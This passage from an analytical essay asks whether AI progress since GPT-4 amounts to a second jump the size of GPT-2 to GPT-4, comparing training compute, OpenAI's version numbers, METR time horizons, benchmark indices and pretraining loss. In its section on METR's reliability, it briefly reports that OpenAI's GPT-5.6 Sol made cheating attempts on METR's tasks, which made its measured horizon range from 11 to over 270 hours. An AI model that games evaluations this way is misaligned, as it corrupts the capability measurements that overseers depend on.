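OpenAI's total computing power kept growing while its final training runs shrank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 100-times rule counts only the final run, so it misses this growth.

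For GPT-5, it isn't clear which training run to count. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5* explains that GPT-5 is a system of two models, one for quick answers and one for step-by-step reasoning, with a router that sends each question to one of them.

### What was the switch to reasoning worth?

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, calculated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning in four steps:

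1. Fit an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score across OpenAI's ordinary GPT models.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model that OpenAI probably built it from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. Read off the curve how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the ordinary model's actual compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's gain was about 9 times. Across three science and maths benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from none to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. So by the half-number rule, OpenAI could advance half a generation with at most a fifth more training compute.

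Only part of this gain comes from training. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which takes more compute each time someone uses them. Ho and Berg separated the two effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that users can run with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking on, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each.

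The estimate depends on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg say that OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than reasoning training. They also did not account for other algorithmic progress, which could make their figure too low. The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg looked at, and showed little gain in creative writing or in guessing where a photo was taken.

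By the same method, whether GPT-5 was a full generation ahead of GPT-4 in effective compute depends on how much reasoning is worth. If the 8.4-month halving trend continued from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, until GPT-5's release three years later, algorithms supplied a factor of about 20. Counting reasoning as another factor of 10 raises that to about 200, so OpenAI would have needed only about 2.6 times GPT-4's FLOP to complete a 500-fold step, which is plausible. If reasoning was worth nothing on a given test, OpenAI would have needed 26 times GPT-4's FLOP, and if it was worth a factor of 100, only a quarter. This range is so wide that almost any model could count as a full generation.

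### GPT-6 Astra

After GPT-5, OpenAI's version numbers matched its pretraining runs even less closely. Nesov thinks the same pretraining run probably produced GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had a new base model but only a half number (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*). Nesov puts the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 62 times GPT-4's total. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them and GPT-5.5 possibly another.

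Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and after that developers could no longer scale it cheaply.

The forecast was right. OpenAI said it had built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no FLOP total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to say whether Astra came from a new pretraining run (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

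Astra's compute can still be roughly estimated from its chips. Nvidia's chief executive said they were Grace Blackwell models, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Each has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, eight times that of the A100s OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. A cluster of 100,000 is therefore about 32 times as fast as GPT-4's. If OpenAI ran it for as long and as efficiently, Astra used about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The real figure could be several times higher or lower because the length of the run is unknown.

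The rule fails even with that uncertainty. Two 100× steps up from GPT-4 would take 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, but 100,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year would perform only about 8 × 10^27. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, which would still be far too few.

| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-4 | Compute under the 100-times rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 (a guess) | 0.1 |
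| GPT-4o | 1.8 or about 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 or about 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | less than GPT-4.5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 30 (rough calculation) | 10,000 |

### The case for keeping the unit

One could argue that version numbers track capability even if they don't track compute. On this view, OpenAI uses a new whole number when a model seems as far ahead of the last one as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both. METR's 50% time horizon grew 36-fold (1.6 OOMs) in the first step and 25-fold (1.4 OOMs) in the second.

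But Epoch AI had to use different benchmarks for each step, because models had reached the ceiling on most tests that could measure GPT-3 before GPT-5 came out. It chose tests that were prominent at the time and on which the older model had scored poorly. Such tests leave room for a large gain, so they would tend to show one at almost any step. For some tests, however, Epoch AI had no scores from the first GPT-4 and used later, better versions, which makes the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

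Many people saw GPT-5 as a small step because they compared it with the models released just before it. Wildeford, in *GPT-5* (2025), found it roughly level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA and no better than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, and judged its gain on FrontierMath to be in line with the trend. Users had already seen GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, whereas fewer models came out between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model can therefore be a full generation better than GPT-4 but only slightly better than the models of the previous few months.

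GPT-6 makes the version numbers harder to defend as a measure of progress. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) reports that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 is set at 150, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 162. OpenAI had therefore made 12 of the 16 points of gain before it changed the whole number. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models a score of 61 on its general index, though Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token. Yet on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reports a rise from 7.8% for Sol to 99.9% for Astra.

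### Who chooses the number?

Companies name their own models, and they have commercial reasons to make a release sound important or to hold back a famous version number. Other developers' version numbers are no better as a measure of compute. The table uses compute estimates from Epoch AI, which inferred several of them from test scores.

| Step | Change in training compute |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 9 times |
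| Grok-2 to Grok-3 | 15 times |
| Grok-3 to Grok 4 | 1.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Behemoth | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3 times |

None of these steps is close to 100-fold. The Gemini row compares models of different sizes, since Ultra was Google's largest, and Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI made its estimate. The two Grok steps are the most informative, because the same company raised its version number by one each time, while compute grew 15-fold the first time and hardly at all the second.

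Forecasters can avoid the problem by defining a generation as a 100-fold increase in compute, regardless of model names. One generation beyond GPT-4 would then be a run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. You (2025) expected no new pretraining run of even 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 suggests that developers reached that scale sooner. His estimate is nine-tenths of a generation beyond GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, while the whole number in OpenAI's model names has gone up by two.

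## Has AI made a second jump of the same size since GPT-4?

AI has made a second jump of the same size by one measure but not by others. By early 2026, about three years after GPT-4's release, the length of software task that AI models could complete had grown by the same factor as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By late 2026, physical training compute had grown by only about half as many orders of magnitude as it had between those two models. The older benchmarks and reading tests can't measure a second jump.

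### What "the same size" requires

Two changes can be the same size only on a scale where equal steps stand for equal amounts. Celsius is such a scale. Warming a litre of water from 10 to 20 °C takes about as much heat as warming it from 20 to 30 °C. But water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. Ratios of temperature make sense in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Statisticians call Celsius an interval scale and kelvins a ratio scale.

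Exam marks are close to ranks. They show who did better, but the size of the gap between two marks depends on the questions. Suppose three students score 40, 70 and 80 on a mostly easy exam, then 10, 20 and 50 on a harder one. Their order hasn't changed, but the biggest gap was between the bottom two students and is now between the top two.

Forecasters who ask about a second jump of the same size mean the same ratio of training compute, because scaling laws relate a model's loss to multiples of compute. Developers long ago matched the jump in absolute terms. GPT-4's training run used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP more than GPT-2's, so a run of 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP would repeat that increase.

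A child develops far more between four and seventeen than an adult does between seventeen and thirty, so adding another 13 years to Aschenbrenner's smart high-schooler does not give a second jump of the same size. It gives a thirty-year-old, which is not what he meant by a second jump.

### Physical compute is about halfway

Training compute rose by a factor of 5,250 to 11,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, depending on the estimate for GPT-2. A second rise of that size would take a run of 1.1 to 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Nesov puts the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at an estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 62 times GPT-4's total. Completing the second jump would take a run another 85 to 180 times larger.

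A developer would need about 40 million Nvidia H100 chips for three months to reach the lower target, assuming GPT-4's reported schedule and utilisation. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Training compute has grown by about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year since August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. At that pace, the second jump in compute would be complete in late 2030 or 2031. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the largest language-model runs since 2020, it would be complete in 2029. The lack of a second jump in compute so far doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner's forecast, which included only about two more orders of magnitude of physical compute by the end of 2027.

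### Effective compute is short by a similar amount

A fair comparison of effective compute applies the same algorithmic trend to both jumps. The table uses a low trend (Patel and Han's 1.57 times a year), a middle one (Ho and colleagues' 8.4-month halving time) and a high one (Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year), and combines each with the growth in physical compute. It counts 42 months for the first jump and four years, to August 2026, for the second. It leaves out post-training.

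| Algorithmic trend | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Growth since GPT-4 | Still missing | Complete at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.4 OOMs | 2.6 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | mid-2029 |
| Middle | 5.2 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs | mid-2028 |
| High | 5.8 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | early 2028 |

The shortfall is nearly the same in every row, because a faster trend makes both jumps larger. Nearly all of it is physical compute. The trend affects the date more, but even with the fastest trend, the date falls a few months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. Using Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-2 would add 0.3 OOMs to the first jump and make each date three to six months later.

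Counting post-training could nearly close the gap. Ho's best guess for recent progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, which would add 4 OOMs in four years and bring the total since GPT-4 to 5.8. But the first jump then has to include post-training too, which raises it to between 5.9 and 6.7 OOMs. The second jump would therefore be 0.1 to 0.9 OOMs smaller than the first.

One writer checked the yearly growth rates in Situational Awareness against public data up to June 2025 and concluded that they roughly held. For physical compute, the writer drew a trend line from GPT-4's release that rose by half an OOM a year. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 OOMs above the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below it, and Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below it, on a speculative estimate. Extended to September 2026, the line reaches 56 times GPT-4's compute, close to Nesov's 62.

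The audit's evidence on algorithms is weaker. It multiplied gains of 1.5 times from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), 2 times from mixture of experts and 1.2 times from better data. The total is about 3.5 times, or about 10 times with the most optimistic published figures. The audit spread these gains over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 was released 27 months before June 2025, and spreading the gains over that period lowers the range to 0.24 to 0.44.

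GPT-4 reportedly already used mixture of experts, so that factor is not progress since GPT-4. Without it, the same evidence supports only 0.1 to 0.25 OOMs a year. A reader also objected that few optimisers with such impressive claims get used in big training runs. Developers keep many of their methods secret, so the true rate could well be higher, but the audit doesn't establish half an OOM a year. For unhobbling, the audit gave a range of 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs a year and described the conversion as heuristic.

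### The time horizon has grown by the same factor again

GPT-4's 50% time horizon on software tasks was 3.5 minutes, 88 times GPT-2's 2.4 seconds. A second jump of the same size would bring the horizon to 5.1 hours. Rounding GPT-2's figure to 2 seconds raises the ratio to 105 and the result to 6.1 hours.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The second jump therefore took 32 to 35 months, compared with 49 for the first.

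The dates are less certain than the point estimates suggest, because GPT-4's horizon enters the calculation twice. If h₂ and h₄ are the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-4, the second jump ends at

h₄ × (h₄ / h₂) = h₄² / h₂

so doubling GPT-4's horizon quadruples the target. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, which puts the target anywhere from about 1 hour to 20 hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed the low end by April 2025, with a horizon of 2 hours. The high end is beyond anything METR could measure reliably in the first half of 2026.

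No single release accounts for the second jump. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps, and that progress had instead become steadily faster. He put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

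### How far can METR's long horizons be trusted?

METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models just as the second jump finished. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times are also less certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

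About 15% of the suite is public, and on the private tasks alone Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from five public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate. Fitting a different curve can lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and a cut that large would leave Opus 4.6 at nearly 8 hours. With either change alone, its horizon stays above the 6.1 hours that the second jump required.

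Cheating caused a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Forty hours is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon, or 2.8 OOMs, compared with 1.9 for the first jump. By this measure AI would be about halfway through a third jump. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than 40.

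### The same ratio may not be the same gain in ability

Minutes form a ratio scale, but two 100-fold increases in task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Measured in orders of magnitude, almost half of the second jump lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises.

That result allows a rough correction. If tasks between 2 and 30 minutes count as equally hard, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was from 2.4 seconds to 2 minutes, a factor of 50. A jump of the same size starting from 30 minutes ends at 25 hours. This assumes that difficulty rises at the same rate below 2 minutes as above 30 minutes. By this estimate, Opus 4.6 had not completed a second jump, and GPT-6 Astra probably has.

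Other critics doubt that the long horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. A widening gap would make the extrapolation overstate the ratio between a later model's horizon and an earlier one's. Nobody has such figures for GPT-2 or GPT-4, so the size of either jump on real work is unknown.

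Models also lag on work that a program can't grade. In METR's November tests, they did worse than people at designing tests of AI and, Newsroom America reported, at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, so METR's software tasks probably show the second jump at its largest.

### Benchmarks and human judges

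GPT-4 scored about 61 points above chance on MMLU. A second gain of that size would require a score of 148%, so percentage scores can't show one. Converting scores to odds removes the upper limit, but near the top of a test the odds depend mostly on how many of its questions are faulty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. The first jump was an estimated 33 to 55 points on it, so an equal gain from GPT-4's score of 125.7 would reach 159 to 181. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162, had already passed the low end of that range. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, below the 173 needed if each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 9 points.

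By the same conversion, Astra's 40-point lead over GPT-4 corresponds to about 4.5 OOMs of effective compute. The middle algorithmic trend gives 3.5, and Ho and Berg's tenfold gain from reasoning would account for the remaining OOM. The match could easily be luck, since the LLaMA data are consistent with anything from 3.7 to 6.7 OOMs.

Readers' judgments ran out even earlier, because untrained readers were already guessing by GPT-3.

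| Yardstick | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | An equal second jump ends at | Latest figure | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 5,250 to 11,000 times | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP | about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | no; 2029 to 2031 at recent growth rates |
| Effective compute, without post-training | 4.4 to 5.8 OOMs | 4.4 to 5.8 OOMs above GPT-4 | 2.6 to 4.2 OOMs above GPT-4 | no; 2028 or 2029 |
| 50% time horizon, software | 88 to 105 times | 5 to 6 hours | about a working week | yes, between November 2025 and February 2026 |
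| Epoch Capabilities Index | 33 to 55 points, inferred | 159 to 181 | 166 | only on the lower figure |
| MMLU | about 61 points | 148% | near the ceiling | the test can't show it |
| Readers' accuracy on short passages | 58% to about 50%, reached by GPT-3 | below guessing | about 50% | the test can't show it |
| School age | preschooler to high-schooler | undefined | undefined | undefined |

### One quantity or several?

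The disagreement between compute and task length has two possible explanations. Pretraining compute, post-training and practical ability may be separate quantities that happened to rise together from 2019 to 2023. Or there may be a single underlying capability that compute estimates, tests and task lengths all measure badly.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to the single-capability view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposes pretraining loss, expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure of progress.

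Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences between frontier models. The Epoch Capabilities Index also correlates with METR's time horizons, which suggests that the two reflect something in common. However, Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were only six months old, and the compute totals for several leading models are outside estimates.

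Pachocki's own data count against the single-capability view. OpenAI tested 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 on unseen code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

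During the slow years, models kept improving in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Within that period, METR's time horizon rose 61-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage of training.

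Some of the flat stretch in OpenAI's data may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a tokenizer with longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Neither problem would easily explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because both models came after the tokenizer change.

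In the 2026 figures, loss begins to fall much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index show no matching break. METR suggested an explanation in a research note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use additional output, so one that predicts text better would not benefit equally from longer reasoning. METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

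The timing of the speed-ups also fits the view that several quantities are involved. The forum writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly explains that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once.

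Together, these cases suggest that loss and task length measure separate quantities. Measurement error could blur a single trend, but it would not keep loss nearly constant while task length grew 61-fold and then reverse the pattern a few months later. From 2019 to 2023, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, so loss, test scores and task length all moved with compute. After GPT-4, they could also improve a model through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which used far fewer training FLOP.

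OpenAI's graph starts too late to show how much of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was a fall in loss. GPT-2's weights are public and OpenAI presumably still has GPT-3's, so OpenAI could test both on the same unseen code, correcting for differences in tokenizers. The result would show whether pretraining since GPT-4 has reduced loss by nearly as much as it fell between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
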